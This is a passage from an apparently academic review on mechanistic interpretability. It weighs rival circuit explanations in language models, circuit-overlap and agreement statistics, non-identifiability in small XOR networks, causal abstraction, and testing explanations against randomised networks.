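The evidence has to raise the probability of the second explanation above the square root of its starting value. This rule can be lenient. A hypothesis that starts at 0.01 only has to pass 0.1, so the rule can favour adding an explanation that is still probably false. Glass and Schupbach say they are judging which position explains more, not which one we should believe. For a claim about what a network does, we should also want the second explanation to be probable. The ½ in Good's measure is a choice, and a larger number would raise the threshold.

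We can't put the scores in the ablation table straight into this inequality, because they measure similarity and not probability. There is also a subtler mismatch. A formula without a lexical term denies that the lexical mechanism contributes, while h₁ on its own leaves the matter open. The drop in the score therefore tends to exaggerate the gain. But the table still shows where a gain is possible:

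- For questions about the first entity, the reflexive term raises the score from 0.69 to 0.95, and the test with "cod" gives separate evidence that the mechanism exists. It is worth adding. The lexical term raises the score by 0.01, and two other measures of fit in *Mixing Mechanisms* disagree about whether it helps at all, so there is little reason to include it.
- For questions about the last entity, the lexical term is worth adding and the reflexive one probably isn't.
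- For the middle entity, both raise the score whether or not the other is present, so the best explanation includes all three mechanisms.

An explanation of the whole task, where questions can be about any entity, needs all three mechanisms. Dropping one because it adds nothing for the first entity would leave many answers about the last entity unexplained.

### How much of the positional account survives?

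Newer work strengthens the positional account for short lists. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, measured how a model's state changes when the question switches from one fact in a list to another. Averaging this change over many lists gives a vector that should represent a move from, say, the first fact to the second. Zhou then added these vectors to the model's state on new lists of four facts, with different names and foods. Qwen switched to the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked.

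Zhou also found that the model counts facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the model's state was closer to the usual state for the second fact. In lists of up to eight facts, the states for later facts lay closer together, and the vectors reached those facts less reliably. This could explain why the positional signal blurs in the middle of a list.

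The paper's general claim, that models find a fact by its order of mention and not by name, goes further than this evidence supports. In one of its main tests, Zhou copied a model's whole state from a list with different names and foods. A lexical or reflexive signal in that state would match nothing in the new list, so only position could work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already shown that models fall back on position when the other signals point to missing words. Zhou does accept that models also use lexical and reflexive retrieval for long lists.

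The balance between the mechanisms also depends on training. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of paired prompts on a small transformer trained with text lists of up to eight objects. It relied almost entirely on position, so position is close to the whole explanation of its behaviour on lists of that length. Its accuracy on longer lists was 37.2%. After further training that included images, where objects have no fixed order, it relied mainly on the lexical mechanism even for text, and its accuracy on longer lists rose to 69.5%. Released Qwen models shifted in the same direction when their developers added vision, though the change was small for two of the three generations.

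The evidence limits where the positional account applies. Position remains a good explanation for short lists and for the two ends of long ones, but in the middle of long lists it is a blurred signal that works alongside the others. The combined formula might eventually absorb the short-list account as well. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted it to lists of exactly 20 groups, and nobody has yet shown that the formula, with the same fitted numbers, predicts behaviour on lists of two or three.

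## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

The three mechanisms for finding Ann predict different answers to the same prompt, so an experiment can tell them apart. Most circuits come without such predictions. An automated search returns a list of components and connections, and a second search on the same task often returns a different list. Two circuits with different components aren't competing explanations if they describe the same mechanism, so researchers have to determine whether they do before asking which one supersedes the other.

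### What overlap measures

Researchers usually compare circuits with the Jaccard index,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of connections that appear in both circuits divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tried to make this number as small as possible. They found one circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, then searched for another while penalising every connection that the first one used. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. They share only 96, where two random sets of those sizes would share about 46, so J is 96/2,351, or 4.1%. Each circuit produced the right name every time, even with all the other connections set to zero.

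Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits coexist in the normally working model, unlike backup heads, which make up for damage. One of their own measurements casts doubt on this. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, including 93% of the second circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. If the second circuit were an independent copy of the mechanism, the model should still have performed well. Either the 96 shared connections are vital to both circuits, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit when the first is missing.

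The search may also assemble circuits that the intact model never uses. It adjusts which connections to keep, from a vast number of possible combinations, until the stripped-down network gives the right names. It found a working circuit with only three connections, and still found good circuits after ruling out any one of the three. Running the same search on a network with scrambled weights would show how much of this success comes from the search itself.

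High overlap is no more reliable as a sign of a shared mechanism. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, from five models. When they built the circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. The circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The circuits therefore depended more on the method than on the task.

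The results also depended on the size of the components. When circuits were built from heads and blocks, 89% of the components in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When circuits were built from individual neurons, that difference was 29 points, but only about 4% of a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. These figures are for one of the two methods, and the other gave a similar contrast. Overlap alone would therefore suggest one mechanism for all six tasks when circuits are built from heads and blocks, but a new mechanism for almost every example when they are built from neurons.

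Overlap also depends on how large the two circuits are. A circuit of 10 connections has only a 1% overlap with a circuit of 1,000, even if the larger circuit contains all 10.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also behave differently. In their main task, a model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. They kept this rule fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed set. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, sampling new words for each circuit, which gave 75 circuits in total.

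Their method removes each connection in turn and leaves it out if the model's output barely changes. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for circuits from the same band. The gap was small in every model, from 0.013 to 0.032, so most of the structural difference appears even when the extraction is repeated on the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

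A transfer test goes further than measuring overlap because it runs a circuit on inputs that weren't used to find it. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the circuits were on average only 2 or 3 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on the others. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in those models. That result depends on the three-of-five threshold, since in the largest model the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14%.

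Another of the paper's transfer measures is harder to interpret. The team started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. Accuracy on the other bands rose 81 to 97% as much as accuracy on that band. The paper defines band-specific connections as those found in a single band, but the reported gains equal the entire difference in accuracy between the common core and the full circuit. The added connections therefore seem to include many that several bands share, which we would expect to help more than one band. Testing complete circuits on other bands avoids this problem.

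That test did show one sizeable difference. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rarer words, probably because the rare-word circuits were larger. In a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and the difference in scores was reversed in four of the five models. The circuits for that task also transferred well between bands.

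Some of the apparent differences between studies may come from how researchers run a circuit. In the largest model, the core common to all five conditions scored about 12% under a strict evaluation that used only the selected connections, and 97% under a looser one. This is the 85-point inflation mentioned at the start. A team using the looser evaluation could easily mistake this incomplete circuit for a nearly complete one.

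To check whether the transfer test could miss a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the answer comes from copying or from a table memorised during training. Seven networks learned both rules, and in six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and adding the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

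This positive control shows that the method can detect two mechanisms, but these two were easy to separate because they used different kinds of component. The control doesn't show that the method would detect two ways of copying that both relied on attention heads.

The team also swapped the model's state at the last token between runs with rare and common words. In the models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the words came from the same band. But the swap worked best near the end of the network, where the model may already have retrieved the answer. The result is good evidence that the model stores answers in one format for all bands, but weaker evidence that it finds them in the same way.

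Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why extracted circuits might differ:

- The search is unstable and returns different connections each time.
- Several subsets of the network reproduce the same function, so the search can return any of them.
- The model contains several independent pathways for the task.

Their results support the first two. They say the results are also consistent with the third, but that only ablating several circuits in the same model would provide specific evidence for it.

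### 15,840 analyses of another task

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic, and they might submit a circuit to do so. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts studying the same model would submit compatible accounts.

The study used the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices: the discovery objective, the ablation method, the altered sentences, the metric, the acceptance threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan in advance. One discovery objective failed to run, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these (52.3%), no circuit met the acceptance rule. A fixed program turned each of the 7,561 accepted circuits into a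 claim about which layers the behaviour mainly depends on (early, middle or late) and how widely it is spread.

Two randomly chosen analyses gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, given by 41.1% of the analyses, was that the circuit is widely spread and mainly in the early layers. The second most common, given by 28.5%, was that it is small and mainly in the late layers. The median overlap between circuits was 4%. The choice of metric was the most influential of the seven choices, but using the same metric in every analysis reduced the rate of disagreement only to 59.4%.

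Circuit size explains much of the low overlap. The accepted circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Going by the sizes Mahale reports, in 47% of pairs the larger circuit had at least 25 times as many connections as the smaller. Those pairs couldn't have had an overlap above 4% even if one circuit lay entirely inside the other. The two most common claims might also describe a small circuit and a larger one that contains it, so they don't have to contradict each other.

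Mahale therefore repeated the comparison with size controlled:

| Comparison | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All accepted circuits | 73.2% |
| Size left out of the claim | 57.3% |
| Only circuits of equal size compared | 27.5% |
| Both controls | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of equal size | 42.3% |

The discovered circuits are more consistent than random ones of equal size, so they carry some information. But their 27.1% disagreement rate is above the 20% limit that Mahale set in advance, and it averages over two very different groups. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led to the same claim, while smaller circuits of equal size led to different claims about 45% of the time. The agreement among large circuits isn't reassuring, because random circuits with 1,000 or more connections also all led to one claim.

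### Do the circuits get the same prompts right?

Different claims could still describe circuits that do the same thing. Mahale checked this by comparing which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts on average, but circuits can agree often just by being right often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

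If two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of prompts and kappa is 0. If they always succeed and fail together, kappa is 1. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, which is close to chance, and Mahale concludes that they aren't interchangeable.

The conclusion holds if "interchangeable" means making the same errors, but it doesn't follow that the circuits contain different mechanisms. A third of them had only 10 connections. Accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%, and if a circuit only has to choose between two names, 51% is about what guessing would give. Two guessing circuits will agree no more than chance predicts, and their lack of agreement isn't evidence about how the intact model does the task.

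The acceptance rule probably let such circuits through. It rejected 78% of analyses that used sufficiency as the metric but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, so analyses using comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the accepted circuits instead of the intended 25%. Comprehensiveness normally measures how much damage removing a circuit does, and a few connections can be essential to a task without being able to do it alone.

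### A rule for filing explanations

Mahale proposes that a provider should be allowed to file a claim only if enough defensible analyses support it. The provider first lists the analysis options that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims. If π* is the share of analyses that give the most common claim, and α is the share of dissent that a regulator will tolerate, the rule is

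π* ≥ 1 − α.

Mahale considers tolerances of 5, 10 and 20%, which require agreement of 95, 90 and 80%. The 41.1% agreement in the GPT-2 study is below all three thresholds, as is the 72.9% for the vaguest version of the claim, which has only two possible values. The provider would also have to report how many analyses the acceptance rule discarded.

The rule spares regulators from deciding which analysis is right, but agreement doesn't make a claim true or informative. Random circuits of 1,000 connections would pass with 100% agreement, because they all produce the same claim. The share also depends on which analyses are counted, so a provider could raise it by adding near-copies of a favourable method. The rule is a reasonable minimum for a stable claim, but a claim that passes it still needs evidence that the mechanism exists.

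Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, remove the unstable parts of a circuit by running a discovery method on many random subsets of the data and keeping only the components that it selects consistently. They can prove, with 99.9% confidence, that each decision to include or exclude a component would stay the same if a limited number of examples were added, deleted or replaced. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, their circuit reached perfect accuracy with 58% fewer connections than the ordinary method needed.

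The guarantee covers changes to the data but not to the metric or discovery method. In Mahale's study, requiring everyone to use the same random sample of prompts lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points, so this kind of stability would probably have helped little there. Even a perfectly stable circuit may not be the only one that works, since a method might always pick the same one of two equally good circuits.

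### How can both results hold?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether structurally different circuits do the same thing, but they compared different kinds of circuit:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Copying a word | Mary and John |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of words | Seven analysis choices |
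| Discovery | One method that removes connections in turn | Six objectives that estimate each connection's importance |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the model's, above 70 million parameters | 51 to 95%, depending on size |
| Agreement on individual prompts | 78 to 93%, above 70 million parameters | 60% |
| Kappa | Near 0 within a band, 0.15 to 0.27 across bands | 0.015 |

The last row is the most useful for reconciling them. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a kappa near zero for circuits from the same frequency band, even though those circuits were accurate and transferred well. Circuits from the same band always came from different samples of words, which may be why their kappa was lower than the kappa for circuits from different bands. A low kappa is therefore compatible with circuits that share one mechanism but were extracted noisily. If each search omits a few different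 useful connections, each circuit will fail on a few different prompts.

So both sets of measurements can be right. Circuits for a simple task differ in structure but do roughly the same job when researchers use one discovery method and require high accuracy. When they use many methods and accept even circuits that perform no better than guessing, neither the circuits nor the claims agree. Mahale's study shows that researchers can't treat the output of one defensible analysis as the model's mechanism, but not that GPT-2 small has many mechanisms for the task.

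The remaining uncertainty is whether accurate circuits found by different methods would also agree. Large circuits can't answer this in Mahale's data, because their claims would be the same even if they were random. A better test would combine the two designs:

1. Apply Mahale's range of analysis choices to both tasks in the same models.
2. Keep only circuits of similar size that preserve, say, 80% of the model's accuracy under one strict evaluation.
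3. Compare the circuits' logit differences on each prompt, since accurate circuits make too few errors for kappa to be informative.
4. In the intact model, ablate the connections found only in circuit A, those found only in circuit B, and both sets together.

If the logit differences rise and fall together, the circuits probably describe one mechanism. If the model can still do the task after either ablation but not after both, it probably has two pathways. Mahale has planned a smaller replication on the Mary and John task in Pythia-160M, one of the models in the copying study. This would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task, but it would not isolate the effect of the acceptance standard.

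### Why do alternatives appear when a model is unsure?

The threshold for calling a circuit successful can produce alternative circuits even when the parts work together. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example with groups of neurons small enough to test completely. The study follows a demonstration by the company Goodfire, which removed 18 neurons from a large model. When asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the model then answered "Simba", the main character, instead of "Scar".

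Yavuz tested three smaller models on similar two-step questions. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

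Such alternatives were much more common when the model's confidence was low. They appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's logit was less than 4 above the intermediate answer's, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, and the questions in the two groups differed, so this pattern is only suggestive.

Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Suppose that each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2.8, any six neurons can change the answer, so the group can be split into two halves that each suffice. If the margin is 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine share at least six. The neurons do the same thing in both cases. Yavuz found that the effects of the real neurons came fairly close to adding up in this way, so many of the alternative subsets may be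 parts of one mechanism, each large enough to change the answer when the margin is small.

Another experiment in the same paper shows a weakness in transfer tests. In a 600-million-parameter model, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27% and had nearly the same effect on new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, so the model depended on their signal but apparently didn't use it to distinguish Paris from Stockholm. An effect can transfer because two tasks share a mechanism or because both depend on a constant background signal. Swapping in values from other inputs helps distinguish these two cases.

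### Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

In all these comparisons, the evidence for a shared mechanism is based on the behaviour of particular circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a more direct test of whether two models use the same algorithm, which doesn't require knowing what the algorithm is. The paper defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

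Nobody can check every possible network, so the test samples some. It makes variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task. It then measures whether a variant's internal representations are closer to those of its own original or the other model. If the two models share an algorithm, a variant should be closer to its own original about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if the variants are always closer to their own originals.

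Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and made 100 networks from each. Four programs sorted the numbers and two looked for duplicates by counting. Networks from the same program had high congruity. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting network averaged 0.01, so the score also gives some idea of how different two algorithms are.

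On the Mary and John task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The result is weaker evidence than the test on known programs, because the families also differ in their training, which could affect their representations without changing the algorithm.

Researchers also need a circuit before they can run the test, because they have to know which components they can safely alter. This is a problem when one model has several acceptable circuits. In GPT-2 small, altering everything outside one of the two circuits that Chen and colleagues found would disrupt most of the other, so the result could depend on which circuit the researchers found first.

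## What if every test is passed by both rivals?

When a search through a language model returns two acceptable circuits, nobody can tell how many others it missed. In a network with only a few neurons, researchers can try every candidate. Méloux and colleagues did this and found that many explanations usually pass the accepted tests, including some that contradict one another. The tests' failure to pick out one explanation is called non-identifiability.

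### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. A network can't compute XOR in one step, so explaining how it does so requires identifying simpler steps, such as checking whether both inputs are 1, and the neurons that hold the results.

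They first worked from circuits to algorithms. They ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those with a circuit error of zero. Then, to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, they chose a cut-off for its activation and checked whether the pattern of high and low values matched a gate applied to the neurons feeding it.

They also worked in the other direction. They took two formulas for XOR, tried to place each intermediate step in every possible group of neurons, and kept the placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Uniqueness failed in all four ways it could:

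| What might have been unique | What they found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 perfect circuits |
| The reading of a given circuit | 536 consistent readings per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Both of the formulas they tried |
| The location of an algorithm | 159 perfect placements for the two formulas |

In a second network of the same size, they tried all 56 formulas that the network was deep enough to hold. Four of the formulas fitted, in 12 placements.

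The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These counts are underestimates because the circuit-first search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

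Training conditions affected how many explanations fitted a network, but none of them removed the problem. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the number stopped falling at about four gates. Training to a very low loss slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

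### How many of these are really rivals?

The totals make the conflict look larger than it is. Adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, but nobody would call the two rivals. Many of the readings are also more alike than the totals suggest. The paper lists all 24 readings of one circuit in the second network, and the first two give every neuron the same value on every input. They differ only in what the output neuron would do if both neurons feeding it were 0, which never happens on the four possible inputs. A researcher could create that combination by copying the two values from different runs, and the result would rule out one of the two readings.

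The 24 readings fall into six groups of four, and the readings within a group give every neuron the same value on every input. The groups differ only in where they put the cut-offs. One neuron, for example, has a high activation when neither input is 1, a medium one when only one input is 1, and a low one when both are. The neuron seems to compute "neither" if the cut-off is high and "not both" if it is low. A fuller description, that the activation falls as the number of 1s rises, accounts for both labels.

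This result shows that some of the surplus comes from tests that never intervene on the neurons being interpreted. It covers only one circuit, so the other readings may not collapse in the same way.

### What does it take to implement an algorithm?

A stricter standard comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when one causal model is a simplified version of another. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The network L and the algorithm H are both treated as causal models. Each variable in the algorithm gets its own group of neurons, and a map τ translates the neurons' activations into the variables' values. A second map, ω, translates each intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The requirement is

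τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Under the definition, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. This must hold for interventions on several variables at once as well as on one, so a perfect interchange score for each variable separately is weaker evidence than the definition requires.

One of their examples is a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. In a version built by hand, a number represents each object. For the first pair, one neuron computes the first number minus the second, and another computes the second minus the first, with negative results set to zero. Both neurons are zero exactly when the numbers match, so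 together they encode the variable "the first pair matches".

In trained networks, variables rarely match separate groups of neurons. Earlier work on a network that had learned this task found no groups that matched, but did find the variables after rotating the activation space, so that each variable corresponded to a direction across many neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a translation of the activations before the grouping. The grouping still matters because agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

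### A mapping that can do anything

How much the definition excludes depends on which translations it allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if translations can be arbitrarily complex, it excludes almost nothing. Every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, given a few conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
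- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers, to hold the algorithm's steps in order.

The rough reason is that if a layer's activations still identify the input, a complex enough translation can compute from them the value of any variable in any algorithm. When someone changes that variable, the translation can select activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires, almost regardless of the network's own intermediate steps.

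The experiments are more worrying than the theorem, because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the Mary and John one, with an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. Their translation was a neural network trained to make the algorithm fit. An eight-layer version reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. The translation worked even on models with random weights. In these cases it must be supplying the ability the model lacks.

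### Which mappings should count?

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. These were much better at distinguishing trained models from untrained ones. On the Mary and John task, they came close to a perfect score only once the Pythia model was fully trained. Later layers can also easily use a variable that a linear map can read. Sun and Toneva's definition of a representation likewise allows only linear maps of limited size.

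But the assumption that networks store information linearly may be wrong. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, though they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations, but admit that they have no principled way to choose a map when there isn't. Linearity wouldn't guarantee a unique answer either, since the XOR networks allowed too many placements even without a rotation.

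Geiger and colleagues accept that in a minimal sense a network implements every algorithm that some translation fits, because the translation tells us how to control the network. But they argue that not every such fact explains much. We usually want an explanation to predict what a network will do on new inputs or after more training, and a contrived translation is unlikely to help with either.

One test of this kind is to train a translation on sentences with one set of names and test it on sentences with different names. When Sutter and colleagues did this, the translation's accuracy was low. That is a good reason to reject the translation, whether or not it is linear. But the test may still leave several algorithms whose translations all generalise.

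### Can explanatory virtues break the tie?

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by asking which is simpler or explains more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt these explanatory virtues to interpretability in *Evaluating Explanations*, and regard them as signs that an explanation is true, not just convenient. The main ones for choosing between rivals are:

- Simplicity, which can mean positing fewer entities, having a shorter description or being generated by a shorter program. These measures can disagree.
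- Fruitfulness, the probability that the explanation gives to observations nobody had when they proposed it.
- Being hard to vary. If k(E) is the complexity of explanation E, no small edit to E should increase log Pr(data | E) − k(E). An explanation fails if someone can trim it without losing accuracy.

They also value unification, which measures how much better an explanation accounts for many observations together than one at a time. They find that circuit researchers neglect it because they tend to study each circuit separately. Induction heads are a partial exception, since models reuse them for many tasks.

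Two of the formulas that fitted the second XOR network make a good test case:

- The short formula is NOT (both OR neither). It places "both" in the second neuron of the first hidden layer and "neither" in the first.
- The long formula is [NOT (both OR neither)] AND (at least one). It keeps those two placements, puts "at least one" in the third neuron, and puts the result of the square brackets in the next layer.

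| Virtue | Which formula does it favour? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the four inputs | Neither, since both are always right |
| Simplicity | The short one, with two intermediate steps instead of four |
| Hard to vary | The short one, because deleting "AND (at least one)" from the long one changes no answer |
| Unification | Neither, since both cover one behaviour in one network |
| Fruitfulness | Unknown until someone tests a new prediction |

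The short formula seems better because it is simpler, but simplicity is only as reliable a guide as the expectation that training produces simple mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues give some support for this expectation, since networks tend to learn in ways that compress their data. But trained networks also contain duplicate and leftover parts, so the long formula could be right about a step that the network doesn't need.

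An experiment would be a better way to choose between these two formulas than a preference, and there is one for which they predict different results. It runs the network on the inputs 0 and 0 but copies in the first neuron's activation from a run on 0 and 1, which changes "neither" from true to false. The answer should become 1 under the short formula but stay at 0 under the long one, because "at least one" is still false in the third neuron. The paper lists both formulas as perfectly aligned, which seems impossible if the score covers this swap, as its definition says it should. Méloux and colleagues let a mapping leave some activations unassigned, which may be how both passed. Either way, the fruitfulness row is worth filling in first, because that requires new evidence about the network.

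### Two minimal circuits that nobody can rank

Some ties cannot be broken by any such preference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this with a two-part system. The input X is 0 or 1, parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. The four possible circuits are A alone, B alone, both parts, and neither.

If the test is to set everything outside the circuit to 0 and compare outputs, the first three circuits all pass perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two, one with only A and one with only B. Swapping A and B doesn't change the system, so the two circuits must score the same on simplicity and on any other standard that treats the parts alike, and choosing one would be arbitrary.

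A richer test does find a unique answer. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the system outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0 because it omits A. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit with A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both parts predicts every output correctly. Preferring small circuits had therefore left a tie between two wrong answers and excluded the correct one.

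The example is easy because it is clear which interventions to try. In a large network, two pathways may duplicate each other on some inputs but not others. The paper acknowledges that finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem.

### Explanations as statistical hypotheses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability methods make comparable mistakes, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical hypothesis. They would specify in advance which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations they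 will consider, and how they will measure error. The best explanation has the lowest average error, and the task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves it.

They would also compare the result with stated alternatives. The simplest alternative is that the method would do as well on a network with no relevant mechanism. To test it, researchers apply the same method to B copies of the network with random weights and calculate

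p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, none of which matches the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Comparing a model with randomised copies of itself can overturn a result. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, identified whether a film review was positive far better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. Much of the information the probes found was already available in the words themselves.

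The same reasoning applies to the eight-layer translation in the Mary and John experiments. It scored about as well on random models as on trained ones, so its success on a trained model is no evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

Beating a random network doesn't decide between two rivals, since both may do so. To decide between them, the questions must include some on which the rivals disagree. If at least one candidate answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, and removing them can only enlarge it. Researchers still choose the questions and could choose ones that suit their favourite, so the paper requires them at least to disclose their choice.

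### Does it matter which one is true?

Perhaps we don't need to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which several explanations are acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network. Classical mechanics is a precedent, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the realist reply in their paper on the philosophy of interpretability. They argue that a network that generalises contains its own explanation, which consists of the computations it performs on its learned representations. An explanation should match those computations, and one that only reproduces the outputs can be false even if it is useful. They allow that the best explanation depends partly on what its users want, including how much precision they need.

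The pragmatist is right about some pairs. A third formula for the second XOR network, "at least one AND not both", uses the same neurons as the short formula but swaps the meanings of 0 and 1. The two formulas are the same explanation in different notation, so there is nothing to rank. But most rival explanations in interpretability have matched only on the tests that somebody happened to run. If they describe different steps, they may make different predictions about an unusual prompt or the effects of further training. Someone who cares only about prediction and control then has a practical reason to find out which is right. The realist can't claim to have found the network's own algorithm while an incompatible one passes the same tests.

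### When is "undecided" the right verdict?

The correct verdict is "undecided" when two explanations of the same behaviour make incompatible claims about the network, both have passed tests that either could have failed, and nobody has a workable experiment for which they predict different results. If such an experiment exists, as it does for the short and long formulas, the verdict should wait until someone has run it.

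Several pairs of explanations that look undecided can be described more accurately. Formulas that differ only in notation are the same explanation. "Neither" and "not both", as labels for one three-level neuron, are each partly true, and a fuller description includes both. In the system with two copies, a researcher who has only ablated parts can't yet tell whether the explanation is A alone, B alone or both together. Setting each part to 1 separately shows that A and B are complementary.

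The hardest case is when two algorithms each fit the network through a different translation and both translations also work on new inputs. More swaps of the same kind may not separate them, because each translation already accounts for those. Independent evidence about how the network stores information would help, as would an input on which one translation fails. Until then, a researcher can reasonably work with the simpler algorithm but has no grounds for calling the other superseded.

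## How should partial and non-exclusive explanations be reported?

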